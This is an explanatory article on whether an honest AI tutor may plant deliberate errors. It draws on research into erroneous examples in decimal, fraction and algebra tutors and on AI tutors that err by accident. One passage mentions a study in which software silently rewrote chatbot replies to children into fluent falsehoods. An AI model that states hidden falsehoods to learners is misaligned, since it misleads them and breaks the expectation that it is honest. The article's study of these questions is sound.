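# Should an honest AI tutor plant deliberate errors for learners to find?

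## What planting an error means, and why honesty is in question

An AI tutor is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that explains material to a learner, sets problems and comments on the answers. A *planted error* is a false step or statement that the tutor, or the software around it, inserts on purpose for teaching. Human teachers planted errors long before language models existed. The standard written form is the *erroneous example*, a worked solution with one or more wrong steps that the learner has to find, explain or correct. Such examples are meant to deepen a pupil's understanding of the mathematics, and *Can Erroneous Examples Help Middle-School Students Learn Decimals?* (2011) tested this in the classroom.

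People also expect an AI assistant to be honest, and an honest assistant has a reason not to state falsehoods. So if a tutor plants errors, we need to explain why this is not lying, or why it is acceptable even if it is. Even a single sentence of primary-school arithmetic raises most of the difficulty.

### One wrong sentence about decimals

A tutor asks a learner which is larger, 0.25 or 0.7. The learner then reads: "0.25 is larger, because 25 is larger than 7."

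That is false, since 0.7 is seven tenths and 0.25 is only two and a half tenths. The reasoning treats the digits after the point as a whole number, and many children think this way. Kaye Stacey and Vicki Steinle tested 3,204 Australian students between 1995 and 1999. According to the University of Melbourne's *Prevalence and Persistence of Misconceptions*, 74% of those in Year 4 followed some version of the rule that a longer decimal is larger. The share was 46% in Year 5 and 5% by Year 10. A student who followed the rule on one test still had a 44% chance of doing so on the next, about six months later.

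Caitlin, a Year 5 pupil in the University of Melbourne's *Whole Number thinking*, expects the number after 4.9 to be 4.10. Her belief can last for years if her class mostly compares decimals of equal length, where the wrong rule gives right answers. For example, a pupil who thinks 0.71 is larger than 0.25 because 71 is larger than 25 will get full marks. A tutor therefore has a good reason to ask about 0.25 and 0.7, and to say that 0.25 is larger because 25 is larger than 7, so that pupils can examine the reasoning. But something like half of a Year 5 class may already agree with that statement, and the pupils who most need to catch the error are therefore the least likely to.

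### What the learner knows, and whose mistake it is

Whether it is honest to show a pupil this sentence depends on what the pupil knows about the error and on who is presented as having made it. These two things are easy to confuse.

There are four levels of disclosure, defined by what the pupil knows. If the error is *marked*, she knows that this particular item is wrong. If it is *announced*, she knows that the lesson contains planted errors but not where they are. If she is *warned*, she knows only that the system may be wrong, which is all she would learn from the small print under a chatbot. If the error is *hidden*, nobody has told her that anything might be wrong.

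The tutor can present a wrong step as someone else's work, such as a fictional student's (an *attributed* error), or as its own answer or explanation (an *own-voice* error). It can use any level of disclosure with either kind.

| | Attributed to a fictional student, Sam | In the tutor's own voice |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | "Sam's answer is wrong. What was he thinking?" | "My next answer is wrong. What is the mistake?" |
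| Announced | "Some of Sam's ten answers are wrong." | "Some of my ten explanations contain deliberate errors." |
| Warned | Sam's answer, with a general notice that the AI can make mistakes | The tutor's answer, with the same notice |
| Hidden | Sam's answer, with no notice | The tutor's answer, with no notice |

The top left cell is the mildest case, and much of the research on erroneous examples falls there. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2012) had middle-school students identify, explain and correct a fictional student's decimal mistakes. The students had no reason to think the software was presenting those mistakes as correct.

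Attributing an error to someone else doesn't make it honest. The UAF Center for Teaching and Learning's *Lying, deceit and effective teaching* describes an online discussion in which a student called Mary thanks her classmates, Liz and Freda, for correcting her about the physicist Michael Faraday. Mary is the instructor, posing as a student so that the others will have somebody to correct. Liz and Freda come away with the right idea about Faraday but wrongly believe they were talking to another student. An error in the teacher's own voice, on the other hand, can be entirely open, as when a teacher writes a bad proof on the board and asks the class what is wrong with it.

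The difference between warning students about errors and announcing planted ones also matters. The education writer Neil Postman (1995), in *The Error of Our Ways*, drafted a speech that does both, for teachers to give on the first day of a course. The teacher first admits to being fallible, warns students to expect factual errors, and asks them to report these at the start of the next class, with reasons and sources. The teacher then announces that there will also be some "patently untrue statements" put in deliberately, to keep everyone awake. The warning alone would not have covered these, because it gives students reason to expect honest slips but not deliberate errors.

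### Planted and accidental errors

An *accidental error* is a mistake that nobody intended the system to make. Current AI tutors make few of them in some settings. In a UK classroom trial, human tutors checked the messages that LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, had drafted for pupils. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports factual inaccuracies in five of the 3,617 drafts. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3, and the supervising tutor corrected it before sending the message.

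To a learner, an accidental error and a hidden planted one look the same. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students and their tutors, includes a student whose AI tutor accepted a wrong description of a piece of code. According to the description, the code removed everything except strings, when it should have been the strings that were removed. The student noticed the mistake only when the tutor displayed model answers, called it "expected", and guessed that AI doesn't remember much. That was a reasonable guess about an accidental error. If a designer had planted the error, the student would presumably have made the same guess and been wrong about the tutor, as well as temporarily wrong about the code.

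This is a practical reason to care about the *reveal*, when the learner finds out which statements were planted and what is correct. Students in that study thought less of a tutor after noticing a mistake, but they usually explained it away or played it down, especially if the tutor admitted the mistake and fixed it. Without a reveal, the tutor does neither for a planted error. Hidden planting has already occurred in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), where the software rewrote some chatbot replies into fluent falsehoods and the interface gave the children no sign of it.

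### Asserting, lying, deceiving

To *assert* something is to offer it as true and invite the hearer to rely on it. A speaker can say a false sentence without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* takes this point from the logician Gottlob Frege: someone who tells you that *if* it is raining there will be umbrella sellers about has not told you that it is raining. Similarly, a tutor could write, "If 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7, then 0.125 is larger still," without vouching for the false claim that 0.25 is larger than 0.7. *The definition of assertion* (Marsili, 2024) sets a strict requirement, under which an asserter commits to a claim by explicitly presenting it as true. A tutor that reports Sam's answer makes a claim about Sam but does not vouch for what the answer says about decimals.

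On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. Accidental errors are therefore not lies, since nobody meant them. A planted error can still be a lie even if the learner catches it, because a lie doesn't have to convince anyone.

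*Deception* is a broader term. People can deceive with a fake uniform, a true but misleading statement or a well-timed silence. Many philosophers use the verb "deceive" only when the attempt succeeds. Here, deception means trying to make someone believe something false, whether or not it works, because the attempt is a better basis for judging a tutor. If success were required, a lesson's honesty would depend on whether the pupil noticed the error.

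All these definitions refer to beliefs and intentions, which a language model may not have. That matters little here, because the encyclopedia allows that a person can lie to others through a machine, for instance by typing false answers into a cash machine. A designer who sets up a tutor to state falsehoods, intending children to believe them, is doing much the same thing.

Acting is the simplest case of saying something false without deceiving anyone. An actor who declares himself Prince of Denmark doesn't believe it and doesn't expect the audience to believe it either. A tutor can play Sam in the same way. The blogger thezvi notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls such statements "performative assertions", which include arguing as devil's advocate and speaking as a character. They are innocent because the audience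 knows they are a performance, which Mary's classmates did not know.

Learners may not define lying as philosophers do. In Maki and Alexander's *Undergraduates' understanding of what it means to lie*, all 65 students agreed that a lie contains a falsehood, but they disagreed about the role of intention. A student might therefore feel lied to even if the tutor's designers have a sound argument that a planted error is not a lie.

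### Why some concealment belongs to the exercise

Marking every planted error would resolve the concern about honesty, but learners would get no practice finding errors because the tutor would have shown them where to look.

The decimal question is a rather extreme example because it has only two candidate answers. Once the tutor marks "0.25 is larger" as wrong, the pupil knows the answer is 0.7. She can still usefully work out *why* Sam went wrong, but she no longer has to notice that he did. The Learning Subwiki's *Error-spotting exercise* makes a similar distinction between detecting an error (and tracing it to the step where it began) and correcting it. It also points out that small disclosures change the task. A learner who knows there is exactly one error can relax after finding it, but one who knows only that there is at least one has to keep reading critically to the end.

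So a tutor that trains learners to detect errors has to withhold something. If it announces that it will plant errors, it withholds only where they are. *My Favorite Liar*, a former student's recollection of a finance course, describes a professor, Dr. K, who told the class on the first day that each lecture would contain one lie and that their job was to catch it. The early lies were obvious, and students caught them. Most students missed the later ones, and occasionally everyone did. When that happened, Dr. K told the students that they each had one falsehood in their notes and would learn which on Monday. A designer would want to track the *missed-error rate*, the share of planted errors that learners have not noticed before the reveal, because learners may believe the errors they miss until then.

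Withholding the location of the error would not usually be called deception. The encyclopedia's entry on lying contrasts a person who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is with a person who mistakenly thinks it is Riga. Withholding information leaves someone in the first position, and many philosophers would not call that deception. Dr. K's students knew that they didn't know where the lie was. But Dr. K delivered the lie like every other sentence in the lecture, so anyone who missed it was in the position of the person who thinks the capital is Riga.

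The teacher's intention can differ a good deal between lessons that look alike. Lemoine (2018), in *To Help Students Find Their Voice and Pursue Truth, Lie to Them*, also announces an own-voice error at the start of term. He tells students that he will fabricate one major topic in the course, with veiled clues, and that they can earn bonus credit by exposing it. He openly says he is trying to fool them, and reports that no class has ever caught him. His essay does not mention telling students afterward which topic he made up. If he never does, some of his former students presumably still believe it. The announcement gave them a fair chance, and he values the habit of open debate that it set off. On the traditional definition, though, this looks like a lie despite the advance notice.

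The announcement that a lecture contains an error can itself be false. Dr. K told students that "every lecture has a lie," but planted nothing in the hardest lecture of the course. The class spent a weekend searching correct notes for a mistake before Dr. K explained that the announcement had been the lie. The students reportedly groaned and laughed. A tutor that did the same would undermine the one statement its learners need to trust for the exercise to work.

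### Finding out whether it works

*My Favorite Liar* is a fond recollection of Dr. K, though its writer admits to no longer remembering the finance well. Anecdotes like this can't show whether planted errors teach the subject better than ordinary practice does.

Better evidence comes from a *randomized trial*, in which researchers assign learners to different lessons by chance. This makes the groups alike on average, so a clear difference in later scores can be attributed to the lessons. A *delayed test*, given days or weeks after the lesson, measures what the learners retained. *Effect size*, written *d*, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If a class that hunted for errors averages 74 points, a class that solved problems averages 70, and the standard deviation is 20, then *d* is 0.2.

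By Jacob Cohen's common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that these benchmarks are misleading for education. According to the Center for Global Development's summary, Kraft's argument is based on a median effect of 0.10 across randomized trials of education programs in high-income countries, and Kraft counts anything above 0.20 as large. Those four points would be a small effect by Cohen's benchmarks but borderline large by Kraft's.

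## Decimal and fraction tutors that show marked mistakes

Much of the research on marked, attributed errors comes from one project, led by Bruce McLaren. *Adapterrex*, from the Institute of Education Sciences, describes the US government agency's grant of about $1.3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for work on a web-based decimal tutor between 2010 and 2013. McLaren's team planned one study a year, with about 600 middle-school pupils overall, and planned to attribute every error to a fictitious student.

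### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose such a tutor shows a pupil Sam's claim that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7, and prompts her to find the mistake. She picks out the comparison of 25 with 7. When prompted to explain what is wrong with it, she writes that Sam read the digits after the point as a whole number, and then she corrects the answer to 0.7. The program marks her explanation and her correction right or wrong, so if she agreed with Sam at the start, she finds out before the exercise ends.

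Pupils in the comparison group answer the same question themselves, without Sam. They also get feedback, and nothing they read on the screen is false.

*Refuting Misconceptions* (Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) describes in more detail the screen of a similar tutor, which teaches fractions to adults. The tutor follows three guidelines from Adams and colleagues. The error should come from a hypothetical student, so that no real student is embarrassed. The program should keep asking the learner for explanations and responding to them. The exercise should have enough structure that the learner doesn't have to hold everything in her head.

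Each exercise starts with a word problem, followed by a fictional character's wrong answer. For example, the character might add the tops and the bottoms separately and get 1/4 + 1/4 = 2/8, which is wrong because 2/8 is only 1/4. The learner picks the character's mistake from a list of three, solves the same problem correctly, and then advises the character on how to avoid the mistake. Right entries turn green, wrong ones turn red, and a button gives hints. The learner can't move on until everything is right, so nobody should finish an exercise still believing the error.

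### Three trials with decimals

*Can Erroneous Examples Help Middle-School Students Learn Decimals?* reports the first trial, in which 255 pupils in grades six to eight worked with erroneous examples, correct worked examples, or problems with partial support. All three groups improved, but the erroneous-examples group improved no more than the others. Misconceptions became rarer over the lesson, especially among pupils who studied correct solutions. The researchers wrote that erroneous examples might be less effective than they had thought, that they might have presented the examples badly, or that the technique might work in laboratories but not in classrooms. They then began redesigning the materials.

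In the next trial, Adams and colleagues gave 208 pupils either erroneous examples or matching problems to solve. The groups did not differ significantly on a test straight after the lessons, but a week later the erroneous-examples group was ahead, with *d* = 0.62. An effect of that size would put the average pupil in that group above roughly 73% of the pupils who had solved problems. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the lead would be about 12 points.

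Two other papers almost certainly describe the same pupils as this trial, so the three papers should count as one trial. *Erroneous examples versus problem solving* (Adams, Durkin and colleagues, 2012) and *To Err Is Human, to Explain and Correct Is Divine* (McLaren and colleagues, 2012) report the same two conditions and the same pattern, with no difference at first and a difference later. The McLaren paper reports "over 100 students per condition", which fits a total of 208. The research team was also largely the same, and it had planned only one study a year.

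McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015), in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, replicated the comparison with 390 pupils, but this time the problem-solving group also had to explain their solutions. Again the groups were level at first, and the erroneous-examples group was ahead a week later. The effect was about half as large, at *d* = 0.33, although McLaren and colleagues calculated it from how much each pupil had improved, so the two figures are not quite on the same scale. The effect may have been smaller because part of the benefit in the earlier trial came from making pupils explain themselves, which both groups now did. Striking first results also tend to shrink when a study is repeated.

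In both successful trials, however, the comparison group solved problems. Only the 2011 trial had a group that studied correct worked examples, and there the wrong examples had no advantage. So there is decent evidence that pupils remember more a week after examining Sam's mistakes than a week after solving the same problems, but it is much less clear that Sam's work has to be wrong. Perhaps pupils would learn as much from his correct work if the tutor questioned them about it just as closely.

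### What the wrong answer might add

One proposed mechanism is that a wrong example exposes a misconception. A pupil who agrees with Sam learns from the tutor's marking that someone who reasoned exactly as she does got the answer wrong. If nobody told her that Sam was wrong, his answer would only confirm what she already believed.

This works only if Sam's error matches hers, and pupils who give the same answer to one question can hold different beliefs. The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* describes children who go by length alone and so think 0.021 is larger than 0.21. Others read the digits as a whole number and think 0.21 and 0.0021 are equal, because 21 and 0021 are the same number. Still others think 0.43 is larger than 0.5 but know that 0.043 is smaller. If Sam says that 0.021 is larger than 0.21, only the children who go by length will recognize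 their own reasoning. *To Err Is Human, to Explain and Correct Is Divine* describes its ultimate research question as how to aim erroneous examples at each pupil's most deeply held misconceptions.

Explaining why a step fails may matter as much as seeing it. Barbieri and Silla (2023), in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, looked for evidence of this in an earlier algebra trial with 206 pupils in eleven classes. The researchers had randomly assigned pupils within each class to one of four groups. The first group studied and explained correct solutions, the second studied and explained a fictitious student's errors, the third studied correct solutions and then answered questions about a possible mistake on that kind of problem, and the fourth solved the same problems without examples.

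On a test of algebra concepts, all three example groups beat the problem-solving group by similar amounts. On equation-solving, only the example group that had seen errors beat the problem-solving group, though it was not reliably ahead of the other two example groups overall.

Barbieri and Silla then ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether something that happened during the lesson statistically accounts for a difference on the later test. Pupils in all three example groups made fewer mistakes of the targeted kinds while practicing, and this accounted for their better grasp of the concepts, so correct examples reduced misconceptions too. Pupils who had seen errors also wrote more explanations of the principles behind a procedure, which helped to account for their equation-solving. This is suggestive at best, because nobody assigned pupils at random to write good explanations, and those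 who did may have differed in other ways.

Erroneous examples also seem to improve pupils' judgment of their own work. Adams and colleagues found that pupils who had worked with the examples could tell more accurately which of their own test answers were right (*d* = 0.49). This skill is valuable in itself because it helps pupils decide which answers to check. Practice at finding Sam's mistakes may help pupils find their own, though the trial didn't establish that this was why they remembered more.

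In both trials, the problem-solving group liked their materials more than the group shown marked mistakes did. In the larger trial, they also found the interface easier to use (*d* = 0.21 for liking and 0.37 for ease). A company that adjusted its tutor according to pupils' ratings would be inclined to drop the marked mistakes, even though pupils learned more from them.

McLaren and colleagues connect the dislike with the delayed benefit. Harder practice often leads to longer-lasting learning, an effect psychologists call *desirable difficulty*. Confusion might therefore be what makes planted errors work. *More confusion and frustration, better learning* (Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea using computer logs from an earlier decimal trial. In such studies, human observers first label pupils' emotional states, and a machine-learning program then finds the patterns of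 behavior in the logs that go with each label. Richey explains in a companion paper that observers often can't tell confusion from frustration in a pupil's use of the software, so the researchers combined the two into "confrustion".

As expected, pupils working with erroneous examples showed more confrustion, a mix of confusion and frustration. But in both groups, pupils who showed more confrustion scored lower on the immediate and delayed tests, though the link was weaker in the erroneous-examples group. Richey and colleagues conclude that the pupils given erroneous examples learned more despite the confusion, not because of it. This weakens one argument for hiding errors, that thoroughly confused learners will think harder.

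### Beginners have more to keep in mind

Finding an error takes a lot of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues explain that the learner has to recall the correct steps, keep them in mind while looking for the wrong one, work out why it is wrong, and then fix it. Someone who barely knows the correct steps may have nothing to compare Sam's work with.

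According to Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues, Große and Renkl (2007) asked university students to explain correct and erroneous solutions to probability problems on paper. Students who already knew a good deal learned more from the erroneous solutions. Students who knew little learned from them only when the researchers explicitly highlighted the errors. This suggests that a tutor that hides its errors may not help students who know little.

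Heemsoth and Heinze (2014) taught sixth-graders to multiply and divide fractions over eleven lessons. The pupils who studied errors learned more about which strategies don't work. But studying errors helped only pupils with high prior knowledge learn fractions, while weaker pupils did better with correct examples.

Other studies suggest the opposite. Barbieri and Booth (2016) found that incorrect algebra examples particularly helped pupils with low prior knowledge, perhaps by drawing their attention to where people go wrong. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra* (2026) accepts this small trial with reservations. Many pupils dropped out, but the remaining groups, 81 pupils in all, were similar enough at the start to compare. In the decimal trials, erroneous examples helped stronger and weaker pupils about equally.

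Differences in how much help learners got may explain some of the disagreement. Große and Renkl's students worked on paper, whereas the decimal tutor led pupils through each step and checked their answers. Stark and colleagues (2011) found that even medical students with little prior knowledge could learn from erroneous cases if they also received detailed feedback. With only a worksheet, a beginner may stay stuck on Sam's mistake because they don't get the help a good tutor would give.

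Erroneous examples had no clear benefit in the adult fraction tutor, even though it offered plenty of help. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues analyzed results from 75 Canadian undergraduates who had never taken university mathematics. They assigned students alternately to a tutor with erroneous examples or to one with the same six problems but no errors. Each student used the tutor for 20 minutes and took 18-question tests before and after. Both groups improved a lot, and the difference between their gains was too small to distinguish from chance.

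The weaker students gained 5.6 points on average with erroneous examples and 3.5 without. The stronger students gained 1.0 with them and 2.0 without, though they had started with almost 15 points out of 18 and had little room to improve. The difference in effect between weaker and stronger students just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), and each group had fewer than 20 students. The results weakly suggest that erroneous examples suit weaker students, the opposite of what Große and Renkl found.

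The students took their final test immediately after using the tutor, and the decimal trials had found no difference at that point either. If the benefit takes a week to appear, this study could not have detected it, so it should not be treated as a failed replication of those trials. Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues report what appears to be the same experiment in *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, and add that the two groups did not differ in how much their confidence in their own ability rose.

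The fraction study also offers little reassurance to teachers who worry that pupils who see mistakes will copy them. Before using the tutor, the two groups made almost the same number of conceptual errors, 109 in the group given erroneous examples and 107 in the other. Afterward they made 72 and 47, respectively. Both totals fell, so the wrong examples did not leave students worse off than before, but the total fell less in the group that had seen them. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Skipped questions may also explain it, because the erroneous-examples group left 96 questions blank on the first test and only 18 on the second, and a student can't make a conceptual error on a question she skips.

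### Pooling the studies

These results are mixed, so it helps to average the effects across many studies in a *meta-analysis*. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) pooled 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or with problem-solving. The average was *g* = 0.136, where *g* is a version of *d* that corrects for small samples. The effect is real but weak, since an average learner who had studied erroneous examples would score above about 55% of the comparison group, and 50% would mean no effect.

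Another meta-analysis is less favorable to incorrect examples. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies of all kinds of worked examples and found an average effect of *g* = 0.48. Studies that used only correct examples had larger effects than those that used incorrect examples, alone or mixed with correct ones.

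The 0.48 describes what worked examples in general add, while some of the studies behind the 0.136 compared erroneous examples with correct ones, a much stricter test than comparing them with plain problem-solving. The difference between the two averages therefore doesn't show that errors reduce learning by a third of a standard deviation. The two results are reasonably consistent. Worked examples are a good way to learn mathematics, most of their benefit doesn't depend on errors, and errors add a little on average in some settings.

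The two reviews seem to disagree about explanation. Alemdag and colleagues found that erroneous examples worked better when learners either had to explain the error or received an explanation of it. Barbieri and colleagues found that prompts to self-explain reduced the benefit of worked examples. The results may differ because a correct example already contains most of what the learner needs, so a prompt takes time and attention for little gain, while an erroneous example without an explanation doesn't show the learner what is wrong. If so, a tutor that plants an error should always explain it afterward, both for learning and for honesty.

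### What the pupils knew about the errors

The decimal and fraction tutors and the algebra trial all used errors that were marked as wrong and attributed to someone other than the tutor. These studies therefore can't show how learners would respond to an error the tutor makes in its own voice.

One advantage of this arrangement was that only Sam made mistakes. The program's feedback and hints were true, and pupils relied on them to find out what Sam had done. When a tutor states an error in its own voice, the learner has to doubt the same source that will later tell her the correct answer. The trials did not test how well that works or how it affects her trust in the next hint.

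One classroom study, *Analysing The Impact of Erroneous Examples on Third-Grade Students' Problem-Solving Proficiency* (García Olivares, del Olmo-Muñoz and colleagues, 2024), did withhold more. It involved 85 Spanish children aged eight and nine. Once a week for six weeks, the children completed a worksheet with five pairs of word problems. The first problem in each pair came with a solution, and the children solved the second. In two of the four classes, the researchers told the children that the examples might contain errors, and included some correct ones so that the children couldn't assume every example was wrong. This was close to the announced level of disclosure.

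After the researchers adjusted for how well each child had done at the start, those children scored higher on the final test than the other two classes, who had seen only correct examples. So it seems that even quite young children can cope with unmarked errors, at least when an adult has told them to look for mistakes.

The researchers assigned whole classes, two to each method, so a difference between the classes could have produced the result. The comparison group also knew that all its examples were correct, which gave those children little reason to read closely. The benefit may have come from having to check everything, and a worksheet with very few errors might have had the same effect.

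The children didn't get the solutions, with the errors highlighted, until the next weekly session, so a child who missed an error could have believed it for a week. The group did better on average, but a few children could still have learned the wrong thing. A tutor that can correct an error within seconds has no good reason to wait that long.

### Learning from errors without stating any

A tutor can get at least part of the benefit without showing learners anything false. Correct worked examples are the obvious candidate, given the meta-analyses. The algebra trial suggests another option, in which the tutor shows a correct solution and then asks about a mistake someone might make. For the decimal question, it could explain why 0.7 is larger and then ask, "Why might someone think it was 0.25?" Barbieri and Silla say this design was partly for teachers who hesitate to display errors in class.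 It matched displayed errors on algebra concepts. On equation-solving, displayed errors clearly beat ordinary problem-solving but this design did not, so it may lose some of the benefit.

Learners also make plenty of mistakes of their own. If the tutor asks a pupil who reads decimals as whole numbers to compare 0.25 and 0.7, she will say that 0.25 is larger, so the tutor doesn't need Sam. García Olivares and colleagues cite a review by Metcalfe (2017), which concludes that people benefit from seeing their own errors followed by a correction, but that seeing other people's errors could harm someone who would not have made them. This is a real objection to planting errors for a whole class, because the errors also reach pupils who never had the misconception.

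Language models have made this alternative more practical because they let a tutor respond to mistakes that no programmer anticipated. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested it with 400 American adults who were learning to turn word problems about fences into equations. After each attempt, one group saw the correct answer, a second saw the answer with a standard explanation, and a third saw that explanation plus an AI-written account of their particular error. A fourth group talked with an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions.

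One problem concerned a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate in one of the sides of length *x*. A participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant answered 2*x* + 2*y*. When the tutor asked about the gate, the participant removed a whole side. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only ten feet, and the participant arrived at 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. The tutor said nothing false, and the only errors in the conversation were the participant's own, which were the ones they needed to fix.

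Participants corrected 64% of their errors in these conversations. On test questions about the skills they had practiced, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who had read explanations. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit. They had also expected the questioning to be more of a burden, but participants found it less frustrating and more interesting than reading an explanation. Erroneous examples had the opposite effect on pupils' feelings, although those learners were children and the comparison was with solving problems.

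The result is promising but not strong. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the advantage did not extend to questions beyond the practiced skills. The conversations took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about 7 for the explanations, and the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra time on more problems. The test came right after the session, so we don't know whether the benefit lasts.

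*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that did include a delayed test. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County Schools practiced mathematics on a computer with or without AI help. Some also had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. After a mistake, pupils with AI help were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer, but they worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. On the test a week later, pupils with both AI help and the three-in-a-row rule had the most encouraging results, but their gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material they had practiced.

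The AI has to step in after a mistake, because pupils often don't ask for help. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. The typical pupil used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors, and the effect on standardized test scores was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year.

Neither of the new trials on learners' own mistakes included a group that studied planted errors, so they don't compare the two approaches directly. The effects are all modest. A designer who cares about honesty might reasonably start with the learner's own mistakes and plant an error only to teach something those can't. Her own mistakes are a poor substitute if the aim is to teach her to check work she didn't produce, such as another programmer's code or an AI tutor's answers. Asher and colleagues' participants had little need to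 check the tutor's answers, because the researchers had given it the correct equation and a written explanation before each conversation.

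## AI tutors that are wrong by accident, with and without a warning

Asher and colleagues could give their tutor the answers because they had chosen the problems. Nobody can do that for a chatbot that takes any question a student brings, so it will sometimes be wrong. The usual remedy is a small-print warning that says so. These accidental errors are useful evidence about planted ones because the tutor makes them itself, in among true statements, whereas the erroneous examples in the decimal tutors were all clearly labeled as somebody else's mistakes.

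### A physics "peer" that students expected to be wrong

Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, gave students a much more prominent warning than small print. In an experiment with 165 undergraduates in an introductory physics course, they told the students to treat the AI as a fallible peer that could answer up to 40% of the questions wrongly. The AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and the researchers did not plant any of its errors.

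The test was the Force Concept Inventory, 30 multiple-choice questions on Newtonian mechanics. Its wrong options match common misconceptions, such as the belief that a truck hitting a car pushes harder on the car than the car pushes back. Students first took a new version written by the researchers. A website then showed them the questions they had got wrong, one at a time. For each one, the student explained their reasoning and then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, which was instructed to correct the misconception.

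Students in the control group also saw which questions they had got wrong and explained their reasoning. But they then answered a question about a historical figure in physics and discussed that with the AI. Everyone retook the original inventory at the end.

The researchers dropped 24 students who had failed an attention check or rushed the final test, which left 141. Both groups had started at about 51%. On the final test, the students who had discussed their mistakes averaged 73.2% and the control group averaged 62.7%.

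Physics teachers often report such results as a *normalized gain*, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

*g* = (final score − first score) / (100 − first score)

A class that goes from 50% to 75% and a class that goes from 80% to 90% both have a gain of 50%, because each has covered half the distance to a perfect score. The measure makes classes with different starting points easier to compare, but it works poorly for individual students. A student who slips from 90% to 80% has a gain of minus 100%.

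Weijers and colleagues report normalized gains of 47.9% for the students who discussed their mistakes and 27.6% for the control group. Applying the formula to the average scores gives about 46% and 23%, so the researchers may have averaged the gains of individual students. The difference between the groups is more than 20 percentage points with either method.

The control group improved by 11 points, even though those students had spent the middle of the session on history. This may be because the new first test was harder than the original, or because the students had taken the original two months before, though nobody had given them the answers. So about half of the other group's improvement would probably have happened without any discussion of mechanics.

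The rest of it, the lead of 10.5 points, is good evidence that discussing your mistakes with a fallible AI teaches you more mechanics than discussing the history of physics, which is an easy comparison to beat. The trial had no group that used the same AI without the warning, so it can't show that the warning helped. It also had no group with an accurate AI, so it can't show whether the errors helped, hurt or made no difference.

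### Whether the AI had to be right

The 40% figure came from a test in which GPT-4o answered the questions unaided. It got 59% right when the researchers described the diagrams in words, and 49% when it had to read the images itself. In the conversations with students, its instructions included the correct option for each question, along with the student's answer and reasoning. It could still explain the physics badly, but it didn't have to work out the answer itself.

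Six physics graduate students graded all 822 conversations. The AI explained the key concept clearly in 55% of them, touched on it in 25%, missed it in 9% and got it wrong in 11%. About a fifth of the conversations contained at least one definitely false statement about physics, and more than a third contained something ambiguous or misleading. For example, the AI might say that a sled goes in a straight line "for a moment" when the sled would keep going straight for a long time.

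Students accepted the AI's explanation in about 92% of conversations, even though the researchers had told them to expect a lot of mistakes. In 6% of conversations, the graders thought the student had misunderstood the concept by the end. If the AI had explained the concept wrongly in all of those conversations, students absorbed more than half of its wrong explanations.

Each question on the first test was paired with one on the final test about the same concept, so Weijers and colleagues could check whether students who had heard a bad explanation went on to get the paired question wrong. Students did about equally well on the paired question whether the AI had explained the concept clearly, vaguely or incorrectly. The researchers suggest that students benefited more from thinking a problem through and discussing it than from absorbing what the AI said.

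That may be right, but they call the evidence "initial", and a cautious designer would not rely on it. Only about 90 conversations contained a wrong explanation of the key concept, so the success rate after such conversations is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points in either direction. The study could easily have missed a real drop of that size. Nobody assigned the wrong explanations at random, and the AI may have made most of them on particular questions whose paired questions happened to be easier or harder. Because the AI had been given the correct option, a student could also hear muddled reasoning and still learn which answer was right.

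The grading is another weak point, because only one person graded each conversation. Weijers and colleagues found much the same pattern when they sorted conversations by how the student had received the explanation. Even students who the graders thought had learned something wrong weren't clearly more likely to answer wrongly. Either these false beliefs faded within the hour or the graders couldn't reliably spot them. A delayed test might have helped to show which, but the trial didn't include one.

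### Feedback that was wrong half the time, or always

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues controlled the amount of error directly. They preregistered their trial (recorded the plan in advance) and randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. Everyone worked through twelve mathematics problems on an online tutoring platform. Three groups received feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of it, depending on the group. The fourth group received no feedback. Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson.

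Learners whose feedback was entirely accurate improved more than those with no feedback, and so did learners whose feedback always contained errors. The group whose feedback always contained errors also took longer and felt more confused than the group without feedback. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was.

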